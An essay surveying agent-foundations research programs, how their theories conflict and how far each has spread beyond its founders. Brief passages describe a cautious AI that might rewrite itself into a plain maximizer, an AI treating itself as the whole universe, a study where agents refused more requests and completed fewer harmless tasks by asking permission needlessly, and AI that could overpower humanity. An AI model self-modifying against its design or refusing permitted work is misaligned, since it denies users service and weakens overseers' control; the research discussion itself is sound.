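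Geometric rationality has a similar gap, because Garrabrant's formula allows different choices about what to average geometrically. The second row averages geometrically over everything that might happen. A gambler could instead average geometrically over the two possible biases and arithmetically over the tosses. The best plan would then be to skip the first bet and afterwards bet everything each time on the side that came up first, and the information would again be worth $49.13.

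In the natural abstractions program, Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which two gamblers who make the same predictions about a coin must share the concept of its bias. Roughly, the tosses must be independent once the bias is known, and different parts of the data must each reveal it. After thousands of tosses, either half of the results is enough to identify the favored side, but after ten it isn't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the gamblers share the concept. In either case, the theorem has no implications for how much to bet.

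The agent structure problem concerns what is inside the gambler. The two accounts could be a very simple machine that always stakes 20 percent of each account's money on that account's side. If the first toss lands heads, the accounts hold $60 and $40, and the machine next bets $12 on heads and $8 on tails, a net $4 on heads. A Bayesian Kelly bettor would now give heads a probability of 0.52 and also bet $4. The first account's share of the money always equals the Bayesian's probability that the coin favors heads, but no part of the machine calculates a probability. Wentworth notes that, more generally, a market of Kelly bettors is equivalent to one Bayesian expected utility maximizer.

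A look-up table with 1,023 rows, one for each possible sequence of earlier results, would also make the same bets. An observer could recover the same probabilities from the Bayesian, the accounts and the table. None of them needs a planner, because a Kelly bettor can choose each bet without considering later ones. Only buying the information takes foresight, because the information's value depends on how many tosses are left, and a designer could replace that foresight with a stored number, $15.72. Altair's degree of agent structure should presumably differ between these three gamblers, but nobody can use it to rank them until it is defined.

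### Where the frameworks contradict each other

The first two gamblers in the table are both expected utility maximizers, one with utility proportional to wealth and the other with log utility, so a difference in price isn't enough to show a contradiction. The disagreement is about the independence axiom. Expected utility maximizers always satisfy it, but worst-case agents and couples that follow Garrabrant's rule can violate it, and preferences that violate it can't be those of an expected utility maximizer.

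According to *On The Independence Axiom*, a great deal of the structure of expected utility theory depends on independence. The post compares expected utility with Euclid's geometry, which people long thought was the only possible one. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the axiom with an argument about sequences of choices. It describes the standard objection that independence rules out some preferences that seem rational, such as the common responses to choice problems devised by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg. Infra-Bayesianism still contradicts the axiom when Kosoy translates it into a game against Murphy, because the agent's preferences among its own options violate independence.

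This disagreement matters for the design of cautious AI systems. A common objection to designs that rely on random choice is that an expected utility maximizer can't do better by randomizing than by taking its best option, so a quantilizer able to rewrite itself would have a reason to become an ordinary maximizer. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* argues that an agent with a suitable set of utility functions has no such reason and would keep randomizing. However, this requires the agent to take into account what it would have done if events had gone differently, much as Alice and Bob did when they kept to Atlanta.

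The frameworks also differ in how they treat the boundary between an agent and its environment. AIXI, the coherence theorems and most theorems about world models assume a Cartesian boundary. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* does too, and classifies agents by whether they value actions, observations, internal states or states of the environment, but it says that such boundaries are "part of the map, not the territory". An AI system that discovered this might start to see itself as the whole universe, or treat becoming a different type of agent as one of its available actions.

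The same post explains why behavior rarely reveals which type an agent is. For example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect simulation. She may care about the real world, or she may care only about what she observes and strongly dislike seeing herself enter the simulation. The second explanation is more complicated but fits everything she does. Being able to translate an agent's goals from one type to another is therefore poor evidence about which type they are.

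Some researchers try to derive the boundary instead of assuming it, and they don't always find the same agents. A strong chess program with frozen weights no longer adapts, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition the agent is generally the process that trained it, not the program. But the program scores high on Kosoy's agency measure. The machine with two accounts does badly on both tests. It would keep staking 20 percent even if the coin started to land heads 90 percent of the time, and its program is too short to score high on Kosoy's measure.

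### Can all of them be right?

A pluralist would reply that partial theories serve different purposes, as a street map and a subway map of the same city do. Wyeth expects agency to need several models for this reason. The coin problem partly supports this view, since it involves three different questions with compatible answers: whether the information can matter, who ends up with the money, and how fast a gambler learns.

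It is harder to be a pluralist about the definition of an agent, since the chess program can't both be an agent and not be one. But much of the dispute disappears when people specify what they want to predict. Kenton and colleagues' definition is useful for predicting that the program won't adapt to new rules without retraining, and Kosoy's for predicting that it will play to win under the existing rules. Both predictions are correct. The definitions become a problem when people use both to support the same inference, for example that a system is safe to leave running because it isn't an agent. Since they classify the chess program differently, at least one must be the wrong basis for that inference.

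The dispute about independence doesn't disappear in this way, because a particular AI system either would remove its own randomization or wouldn't. The theorems on both sides are correct for agents that meet their assumptions. Which assumptions trained systems will come to satisfy depends on selection, but the existing selection theorems don't settle the question, because several of those that lead to expected utility assume something close to it.

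## Who works on each framework besides its originator

If one framework contained the others, researchers in the other programs would have a good reason to adopt it. Use by people outside the founder's circle would be a more modest sign of success.

### How to measure uptake

A framework can have many admirers but very few people working on it. Readers explain it or argue about it, students work on it under the founder's supervision, and collaborators publish with the founder. Independent contributors add something new without the founder's help, which is the best evidence that other people find the framework useful. Rohin Shah was only a reader of selection theorems. When Wentworth proposed them, Shah thought they would be more useful than other research that people had suggested, but he was more excited about studying particular ways of building advanced AI.

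Four measures cover most of what matters:

- Staff. How many people work on the framework full time?
- Independent results. Have people who never worked under the founder proved or built anything with it?
- Outside use. Do people use it for purposes other than AI alignment?
- Survival. Has the work continued after the founder turned to something else?

The main public source on staffing is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a list of active research programs. It estimated that the learning-theoretic agenda had the equivalent of 3 full-time researchers, Altair's group had 2, and research on causal incentives had between 1 and 10, compared with more than 100 for reverse-engineering neural networks. A 2025 estimate for the learning-theoretic agenda was also 3.

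These numbers are very rough. The 2024 list states that its compilers are specialists in almost none of the programs, used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry. A range of 1 to 10 could describe one professor or a small institute. The funding figures are even less reliable. The list gives $123,000 in publicly announced funding for the learning-theoretic agenda in 2023 and 2024, but Kosoy reports spending about $400,000 in a single year. The periods may not match, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

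### Causal influence diagrams

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Carey worked at the institute, which closed in 2024, and Everitt worked at DeepMind. The other early members came from Oxford and the University of Toronto.

*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) lists 13 group members at seven institutions as of July 2023: five at Oxford, two each at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, and one each at New York University, King's College London, University College London and the University of Barcelona. Carey, Fox and Everitt presented this work as a tutorial at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Most of the conference's audience are machine learning researchers with no particular interest in alignment. The tutorial covered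 fairness, manipulation and human control of AI systems.

The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 18 papers from 2019 to 2024, not counting two that a later paper replaced. Most appeared at selective conferences or in journals. The paper with Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal world models received an honorable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, one of the largest machine learning conferences. No other program in agent foundations has a comparable record of academic publication.

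The list also shows that the group depends heavily on Everitt, who is an author of 16 of the 18 papers. Neither founder is an author of the other two, but one of those won a best paper award in 2023. That paper, by James Fox and five others, extends influence diagrams to agents that forget what they knew or did earlier.

Everitt remains active, so nobody knows whether the program would survive without him. It has continued with less involvement from Carey, who did not co-write either of the 2024 papers on the list or the impossibility theorem about hidden knowledge that Korbinian Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026. New people are still joining. Friedl, the theorem paper's first author, is at the London School of Economics, which had no members in the group in 2023.

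The clearest case of independent use comes from South Korea. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model builds the diagram with PyCID, a software library that members of the working group wrote. The model then receives a text version of the diagram as part of its instructions, and can revise the diagram as it learns more.

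Hahm and colleagues, all at the university KAIST, tested this on 4,050 requests to run or write harmful code. With ordinary instructions, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 18 percent of the requests. It refused 31 percent when told to put safety first and 47 percent with the diagram. In a separate test of agents that control a phone, two of the three models completed up to 14 percent fewer harmless tasks with the diagrams, mainly because they asked for permission before reading text messages.

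The models in these experiments are now old, but the experiments show that outsiders could get something useful from the diagrams and the software without needing the theorems. The software checks each diagram for mistakes such as loops and disconnected parts. The language model then generates a free-text analysis of the risks, without applying the graphical criteria for incentives.

Outside alignment, *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also draws on the group's causal models and causal games for a framework with applications in economics, a field it describes as slow to adopt Pearl's causal graphs.

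The theorems on world models have spread further than the other results. ML Anthology's publication index *Richens, Jonathan* lists two papers that Richens and Everitt published with others in 2025 at ICML, another large machine learning conference. One contains the theorem about agents that achieve long goals, and the other is about the limits of predicting agents from their behavior. Everitt, who co-wrote *Robust Agents Learn World Models*, also gave a keynote on this research at an ICLR workshop about world models.

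Several independent papers in 2026, including Nayebi's and Cifuentes's, extended the theorem about long goals. These papers are good evidence that other researchers value the group's work, but weak evidence that they have adopted causal influence diagrams, because the theorem is about Markov decision processes and doesn't use the diagrams.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy runs the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), a small organization that works on the agenda, and has a position at the Technion, a university in Haifa. In an undated appeal on Manifund, a website for funding projects, she described CORAL's team as herself and Alexander Appel.

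Their $400,000 came from five sources:

- The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund
- The Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- A donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it goes

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their share to Kosoy personally, not to CORAL.

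The appeal for a year's salary and costs for a third researcher raised nothing. Kosoy had planned to train this person and then write papers with them. Her list of the most likely ways for the project to fail included not finding anyone suitable and hiring someone who turned out not to be skilled enough.

CORAL has nevertheless found at least one more researcher. Vinayak Pathak, Kosoy's co-author on the October 2026 paper about fast algorithms for robust bandits, lists CORAL as an affiliation. Staff numbers also exclude AI systems, and GPT-6 Astra contributed considerably to this paper by improving its main result.

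A few people besides Kosoy and Appel have worked on the agenda or explained it. Gergely Szücs has worked on it with them, and Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's husband, developed a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. Brittany Gelb wrote an introduction to infra-Bayesianism in 2025. David Matolcsi studied the theory closely and became its best-known critic. Most of the agenda's theorems still have Kosoy or Appel as an author.

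The largest group of newcomers, Aryal and colleagues, built the simulated infra-Bayesian agent. The group consists of 14 participants and a mentor, Paul Rapoport, from SPAR, a program that introduces people to AI safety research. They list affiliations with universities in six countries, and none lists CORAL. SPAR and an organization called Kairos funded the project. Aryal and colleagues describe the agent as the first proof of concept of its kind and say that few people had tried to turn the theory into working systems. A workshop at a 2026 conference on reinforcement learning accepted the paper, and the code is public.

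This is the best evidence that people outside CORAL can use infra-Bayesianism. However, it is a short project by newcomers, and its agent handles only very simple problems. The evidence would be stronger if some participants kept working on the theory or if other researchers built on their code.

Mainstream learning theorists show less sign of taking up the agenda, although Kosoy increasingly writes in their language. Kosoy and Pathak compare their setting with a learning framework by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, in which each hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels and the learner has to guess any label from the true hypothesis's set. This is close to Kosoy's idea of an incomplete hypothesis. The resemblance suggests that the idea is natural and could interest specialists, but it doesn't show that they have adopted it. So far, researchers on the agenda have mostly borrowed from learning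 theory, as Appel and Kosoy did with the decision-estimation coefficient.

Kosoy has worked on the agenda continuously since 2018, so it has never had to continue without her. It would probably be the hardest of the five to hand over, because its parts do not yet form a single theory and she has the clearest idea of how they should fit together.

### Selection theorems

Selection theorems have no organization or staff. The 2024 list does not include them among its theoretical programs, and it names Wentworth under natural abstraction and research on making AI systems accept correction. A forum user who reviewed Wentworth's proposal a couple of years after it appeared called it valuable but had not seen much research on selection theorems since. The reviewer suggested that the problem might be too hard for the field at that stage.

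Wentworth's definition of a selection theorem covers so many existing results that it is easy to overestimate how many people have taken up his program. Soon after he proposed it, one reader suggested that a paper they had already written with James Bell and others might count as a selection theorem. The paper shows which policies certain learning algorithms can converge to when the environment responds to the policy, as in Newcomb's problem. It fits the definition but did not come out of Wentworth's program.

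Nayebi's 2026 theorems are better evidence, because Nayebi credits Wentworth with the idea. By then Wentworth had been concentrating on natural abstraction for years, mostly with David Lorell, so work on the idea has continued without his full attention.

### Dovetail and the agent structure problem

The agent structure problem passed from Garrabrant to Wentworth and then to Altair. The first team to work on it was Altair's at AI Safety Camp, and one of its members, Alfred Harwood, now leads Dovetail with Altair.

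Dovetail grew out of a fellowship that Altair advertised in September 2024. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair writes that 14 people applied, four got an interview and three got a place. A fourth fellow came from the camp project. Some applicants were too weak in mathematics, and others were so advanced that Altair didn't expect to be able to help them.

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for this with a $60,000 grant. By mid-February 2025, Altair had spent about $24,000 of it on the fellows, who earned $25 an hour. That is nearly 1,000 hours of research, about as much as two people do in three months of full-time work, so the 2024 estimate of two researchers was reasonable.

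In the first three months the fellows wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results and two setting out ideas they had not yet formalized. They wrote no papers, because Altair didn't think they had results worth publishing. Getting newcomers up to speed took most of the three months, as it had at the camp. Altair had also let everyone choose their own project, which limited collaboration and made it hard for Altair to follow all four projects. Altair extended the fellowship by several months, hoping it would produce research results.

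Altair, who leads the group, admits to a weak research record: "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." Altair also mentions winning the grant, being repeatedly invited to conferences, and having people choose to spend their time in the group, but doesn't give these much weight, having seen other people attract money and followers without using them well.

ARIA then gave Dovetail a larger role. Dovetail (2025) advertised a second fellowship in which Altair and Harwood would lead four to six people. It offered pay at a rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten weeks of full-time work, and some fellows could stay for a year. ARIA has supported two of the five programs, Kosoy's and Altair's.

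At least seven people took part in the fellowship over the winter of 2025 to 2026. Several were moving into the field from physics or neuroscience. The talks scheduled in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* ranged from computational mechanics to when a reward function can represent a preference. Winter Cross's talk, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", was the closest to Altair's problem.

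Cifuentes was one of these fellows. The advertisement had suggested adapting the 2025 theorem on world models to a more plausible set of goals. Cifuentes joined in November 2025 and had a paper extending the theorem by February 2026, which shows that the program can now produce results. Cifuentes was Dovetail's student but contributed to DeepMind's framework independently.

The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) listed Dovetail's next fellowship in an April 2026 bulletin. The listing, *Research Fellowship (2026)*, offers the same rate of pay, is open only to UK residents and requires a start date no later than June 1. Its stated focus is agent foundations and world models, so new fellows may continue to work more on models than on planners and values, which the agent structure problem also requires.

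### Geometric rationality

Geometric rationality has readers and a few independent contributors, but there seems to be no organization, fellowship or grant for it. The 2024 list does not include it among the theoretical programs.

StrivingForLegibility's posts on geometric utilitarianism are the most sustained independent work. Demski and Harwood made shorter contributions, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* was an attempt to extend the theory at the end of 2025, three years after Garrabrant published it. People who use Kelly betting, Nash bargaining or Thompson sampling in finance, economics and computer science don't count as adopters, because all three methods are decades older than Garrabrant's posts.

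Garrabrant has since worked with others on factored space models, a theory of how causes relate across different levels of description. Dovetail's first fellows read the paper on these models together, so Garrabrant still influences the field, though not mainly through geometric rationality.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Staff | Independent results | Use outside alignment | Survival |
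|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams (2019) | 13 members in 2023, equivalent to 1–10 full-time researchers in 2024 | KAIST's safety prompts (2025); extensions of the world-model theorems (2026) | Some, in fairness, economics and machine learning | Untested; Everitt was still publishing in 2026 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (2018) | About 3 in 2024 and 2025 | The SPAR team's simulated agent (2026) | Little sign of any | Untested; Kosoy was still publishing in 2026 |
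| Selection theorems (2021) | None | Nayebi's theorems (2026) | Little sign of any | Partial; Wentworth moved on to natural abstraction |
| Agent structure problem (2019) | About 2 in 2024; 4 fellows in 2024–25 and at least 7 in 2025–26 | Few, and mostly on world models | Little sign of any | Yes; Altair took it over from Garrabrant and Wentworth |
| Geometric rationality (2022) | None | Forum posts (2022–2025) | Little sign of any | Partial; others still write about it |

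The first column lists the date of the earliest post or paper in each program. Causal influence diagrams do best on independent results and outside use, and the agent structure problem does best on survival. But a question is much easier for someone else to take up than a theory. Altair could work on Garrabrant's question without learning any mathematics that Garrabrant had invented for it.

The table also makes the field look larger than it is, because some people appear in more than one row. Harwood leads Dovetail, has written about geometric averaging and is the first author of one of the 2026 extensions of the world-model theorem. Paul Rapoport, who mentored the team that built the infra-Bayesian agent, appears to be the same Paul Rapoport who co-wrote Friedl and colleagues' paper on causal influence diagrams.

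## Why theoretical frameworks stay with their founders

Most of the theorems in these programs still come from the founders or their close collaborators. In 2023 Nate Soares offered an explanation that would apply to alignment research in general. Soares thought that people capable of leading such research don't "stack", and had tried several times to get them to, without success. If researchers stacked perfectly, a problem that five of them could solve in 20 years would take twenty of them five years.

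### Thirty-year paths

Soares's first premise is that the space of possible approaches is extremely broad. The second is that few people have an intuition that might guide them to a solution, and that most people can't make progress without one. The third is that these intuitions differ so much that each new person who has one will probably start in a new direction. His examples of such people were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Kosoy, who in his view hardly sped up one another's work. He thought good collaborators and support staff might make one of them about twice as fast.

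In Soares's toy model, every leader's approach would take 30 years to succeed, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. Soares considered it normal and even healthy for researchers to pursue their own approaches. Fields often begin with individuals such as Newton or Grothendieck going their own way, and later generations follow the ones who found something. This pattern is a worry only because there may not be time for later generations.

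Several readers objected to the assumption of a fixed 30 years. If success is equally likely to come at any moment, ten separate attempts that each take 30 years on average will produce their first success after an average of three years, the same as if all ten leaders had worked together. Another reader pointed out that this doesn't hold if every approach needs some minimum time. The table gives the expected number of years until the first success.

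| Assumption about each approach | 1 leader | 10 leaders | 100 leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes exactly 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| It could succeed at any time, after 30 years on average | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| It takes 20 years of groundwork, then 10 more on average | 30 | 21 | 20.1 |

A third reader expected most approaches to lead nowhere. If each has a 5 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent with ten approaches and 92 percent with fifty. This assumes they fail independently, but they could all fail if they all rely on the idea that a theory of ideal agents will apply to neural networks.

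Soares had already accepted part of this. In 2022 he guessed that research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would take a century at its current rate, but added that if fifty people worked on such problems, one of them might solve the whole thing. He would have started to think the odds were favorable if there had been a hundred largely uncorrelated agendas.

Kosoy answered Soares directly in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, writing that her program has "a variety of shovel-ready problems that can be attacked in parallel", and an organization called ALTER had announced a prize for work on it. She and Soares may both be right, because he was writing about people who choose directions and she was writing about people who solve problems. Suppose half of a 30-year program is choosing concepts, which only the founder can do, and the other half is solving problems that can be shared out. Ten researchers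 would finish in 16.5 years, and no number of them could finish in less than 15, so adding people could at most halve the time, which is the factor of two that Soares allowed for.

### What a newcomer has to learn

Garrabrant's work on bargaining and the infra-Bayesian work on worst cases led to the same mathematical object. Such convergence should be rare if approaches are as scattered as Soares thinks, though the range of possible approaches may still be broad.

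Another explanation is that founders have not written down the important knowledge. Kosoy wrote her 2023 overview partly because the agenda's technical posts left people confused about its purpose and she kept having to explain it in private. If that was the main obstacle, the overview should have brought in many more people, but more than three years after its publication, Kosoy or Appel is still an author of most of the theorems.

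Frameworks may stay with their founders because the knowledge behind them can't be written down. A contributor to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a forum discussion about recruiting mathematicians, doubts that anyone can direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. The contributor thinks those parts require living with unresolved questions for years, which few people seem inclined to do. This explanation is hard to test because any failure to pass on a research program would fit it.

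In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair writes that his newcomers spent three months getting up to speed, while people on experimental projects can train a small model, run a test and write up whatever happens in the same time. But Cifuentes finished a paper within about three months of joining. He started from a published theorem with every term defined, whereas Altair's first team had to work out what the theorem should be about. Newcomers probably need much less preparation when someone else has already settled the definitions.

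Unfamiliar mathematics is a barrier to learning infra-Bayesianism. LessWrong's index of posts on the theory includes a 2022 advertisement for a paid job helping to communicate it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, written by someone who studied the theory on a scholarship, explains only the part its author understood most deeply and leaves out most of the machinery. But anyone who remembers logarithms can follow geometric rationality, and nobody works on that full time either, so difficulty can't be the general explanation.

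### What a researcher gains by joining

A commenter replying to Soares blamed the forums where most of this research appears. Academic reviewers expect authors to build on earlier work and tend to reject papers that reinvent it. On a forum, reinventing an idea in one's own terms is more fun than building on earlier work and can earn more votes. Altair agrees that the community publishes too little in academic venues and calls this mostly an error.

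Publication does not decide whether strangers build on a framework. Several groups extended the 2025 theorem on world models within about a year, but few learning theorists have built on Kosoy's recent papers, though they can now find and read them. Kosoy and Appel even dropped their own vocabulary from one paper's title, which is "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making", while the forum post about it is called *Infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*. Forum posts are not always ignored either, since Nayebi took the idea of selection theorems from one.

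The effect of money is less obvious. Another person who replied to Soares had met many people who had their own research ideas but believed they had to fit into someone else's program to get paid. Scarce funding would then push people into existing programs, the opposite of what Soares observed. But it also limits how many people a founder can take on, and Altair wished he had more money to give out.

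A large increase in funding will soon test whether a lack of money has kept frameworks with their founders. Resolution, a nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments, launched in 2026 and aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders wrote that no large alignment organization had focused on theory before, and they list agent foundations among their interests. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* promises salaries well above those at universities and other nonprofits. If money was the constraint, some of the frameworks should gain full-time researchers at Resolution. But its founders think the field is short of experienced people, and they don't plan to hire anyone who still needs much mentoring. They admit they may make the shortage worse by recruiting from the same small group as everyone else.

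Finally, people may stay away because they doubt that the theory will matter for neural networks, or that it will be ready in time. In the comments on *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors*, a theorist gave 2030 as a rough deadline for solving alignment through agent foundations, and a reader replied that 2030 looked late. An AIXI researcher lost a bet about the pace of AI progress in 2026 and announced a move toward research likely to yield results sooner. Doubts about timing also helped end MIRI's program. Still, shorter forecasts haven't driven everyone away. Dovetail has kept recruiting, and AIXI Labs opened in 2026.

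### Why causal influence diagrams spread further

The group that developed causal influence diagrams had almost every advantage at once. It built on Pearl's theory of causality, which was already in textbooks, and it published at major conferences. DeepMind and several universities paid its members. With only five frameworks to compare, nobody can tell how much each advantage helped.

The other programs show which advantages are not enough to spread a framework beyond its founders. Kosoy also builds on standard textbooks and now publishes papers. Garrabrant's examples, such as Kelly betting and Nash bargaining, are better known than influence diagrams. Secure jobs explain why Everitt and his colleagues could keep working for years, but not why the KAIST team, which the group did not employ, used their software.

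Outsiders usually took parts of the group's work that they could use separately, such as the software or the theorem about world models. None of them had to accept a view of what agents are or how alignment will be solved. By contrast, someone who improves a regret bound for Kosoy must believe in a long chain of further steps to see why it would help with alignment, although a learning theorist might enjoy the bound for its own sake.

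Modest promises seem to help a framework spread mainly when they come with separate, finished results. A shared language requires less of its users than a single theory, since someone can diagram one recommender system without waiting for the rest of the program to succeed. But Garrabrant promised even less, and nobody built an organization around geometric rationality. The group behind the diagrams has also been ambitious at times, as when it described its goal as a unified theory of incentives.

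### Theorems proved with AI

If a shortage of people who can prove theorems is holding these programs back, AI is quickly changing that. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model mathematical problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that it solved ten of them for less than $2,000 each. In the newsletter Import AI, Clark describes an AI proof of a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008, and writes that such results are rapidly becoming unremarkable.

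AI systems have also proved results about agents, such as a theorem about natural latents, the shared summaries that Wentworth and David Lorell study in the natural abstraction program. Suppose ice forms on a pond and on the greenhouse roof whenever the night's low is below zero. The low explains why both freeze on the same nights, and someone who has seen the pond learns nothing more about the low by looking at the roof. But neither observation reveals the exact low. Whether it froze is a neater summary, because either observation reveals it.

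Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a summary of the first kind approximately exists, so does one of the second kind. In symbols, there is a constant C such that for any observations X and Y with finitely many values, some function Γ of them satisfies

I(X;Y|Γ) + H(Γ|X) + H(Γ|Y) ≤ C · [I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)]

for every summary Λ. I(X;Y|Λ) is the information that X and Y still share for someone who knows Λ, and H(Γ|X) is the uncertainty about Γ that remains after seeing X. Each side adds up the ways in which a summary falls short.

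They offered a bounty for a proof and then spent most of four months on the problem themselves. In August 2025 they published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to rest on it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step that nobody could repair. A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, after about a month of work with language models. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified it.

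The constant in this proof was 1,771, which is too large to be very useful. If X and Y are yes-or-no observations, a summary that ignores both of them falls short by at most 1 bit. The theorem therefore improves on that bound only when the errors on the right add up to less than about 0.0006 bits. With the help of AI systems, readers lowered the constant to 698, then 517, then 96, and finally below 7, which allows errors of up to 0.14 bits. Others showed that the constant has to be above 2 and extended the theorem to any number of observations.

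These people were able to build on each other's work because the conjecture was stated exactly and Lean could check each contribution. Nobody had to share Wentworth's intuitions or trust a stranger's proof. One reader had already written their own Lean version of the conjecture, and confirmed that the new proof established it too.

The first proof was so ugly that Lorell declined to write it out in prose. When a reader asked whether the proof was difficult because some theory was missing, Lorell had no idea. One person who improved the result didn't think it was particularly important for the larger program.

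Other results from 2026 have a similar division of labor. GPT-6 Astra worked from Kosoy and Pathak's notes when it improved their regret bound. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), AI agents found the counterexamples behind the lower bounds on regret, but the human authors had told them what kinds of claims to look for and which proof techniques to try. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an automated system that writes Lean proofs that two programs will cooperate after reading each other's code, but the underlying theorem is more than a decade old.

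### Whether definitions are the bottleneck

In all of these cases, people had already chosen the definitions. Many theorists think their own field still lacks good ones. *Agent foundations* describes researchers as still working out which mathematical objects are right, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Levine, who wants more mathematicians to work on agents, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things to find.

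A participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* gives the example of reasoning about what would follow if a false mathematical statement, such as 7 times 8 being 57, were true. Agents often need to do this, but strictly speaking, everything follows from a false statement, so the object researchers want doesn't exist. Someone first has to decide which properties a substitute should have, and no proof can settle that.

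Someone who works with Lorell reported the same limit in a reply under *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). They found language models good at finding known facts and combining them into dense proofs, but almost always useless for anything novel. It was still unclear whether this held for the newest models. Lorell's proof came later, but it doesn't contradict the report, since Wentworth and Lorell had stated the conjecture themselves.

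But proving theorems and choosing definitions partly overlap. One reader wanted a stronger version of Lorell's theorem, in which the neater summary explains the link between X and Y at least as well as the original. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Suppose X is a coin toss, Y is a noisy copy of it, and the original summary reveals X with probability λ and otherwise says nothing. The neater summary can't reveal X only some of the time, so its remaining errors are 1/λ times as large, or a hundred times as large when λ is 1 percent. Claude then proposed a different strengthening that avoids the problem. This is a small part of the work of choosing definitions, and AI can now do it in minutes. If testing a definition becomes this fast, researchers can try many more of them.

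AI has also made getting started cheaper. In early 2025 Altair tried to hire people to write proofs of the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle in Lean, but gave up because it was too expensive. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* now proposes a public collection of formal statements for AI systems to try to prove, which could include work by Wentworth and Kosoy. Someone has to check that these statements match what the founders meant, because AI systems sometimes add assumptions that make a proof easier. Levine has also opened a repository of problems for mathematicians, with more than a hundred pages that Claude and GPT generated.

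Help from AI models could make these programs more productive without making them less dependent on their founders. A founder who once needed another researcher to work out proofs can now ask a model. The program then depends relatively more on the founder's sense of which questions are worth asking, and newcomers lose some of the easier problems that might have helped them develop that sense.

### When dependence on a founder is a defect

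A framework unavoidably depends on its founder while the founder is still changing its basic concepts. Grothendieck, one of Soares's examples, rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1960s with seminar students who wrote up and extended his ideas. He left his institute in 1970. Four years later, his former student Pierre Deligne published a proof of the last of the Weil conjectures, a main goal of the program, by a route Grothendieck had not planned.

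Someone other than its founder has already taken over work on the agent structure problem, and delays in developing geometric rationality do little harm, since Garrabrant never set a deadline or a goal for it. Of the five frameworks, Kosoy's agenda depends most on its founder. It is only eight years old, which is young for a mathematical theory, and some newcomers have solved problems within it. The dependence would seem more likely to be temporary if someone else had also changed one of the agenda's central definitions or joined two of its parts.

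Dependence on a founder does more harm when it leaves mistakes undetected. Wentworth and Lorell planned to rebuild their work on a false proof, and two people outside their partnership found the flaw. In a program that only its founder understands well, an error like that could last for years. A formal proof checker now catches invalid steps, but noticing that a definition is wrong takes another person who understands its purpose.

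One reader of Soares's argument estimated that a new field needs 20 to 30 years before a younger generation seriously criticizes its founders' ideas and finds common ground between them. That delay would be acceptable in most branches of mathematics, but Kosoy and Soares both want the theory before anyone builds an AI system that can overpower humanity. For that purpose, a problem that lasts 30 years may be as bad as a permanent one.
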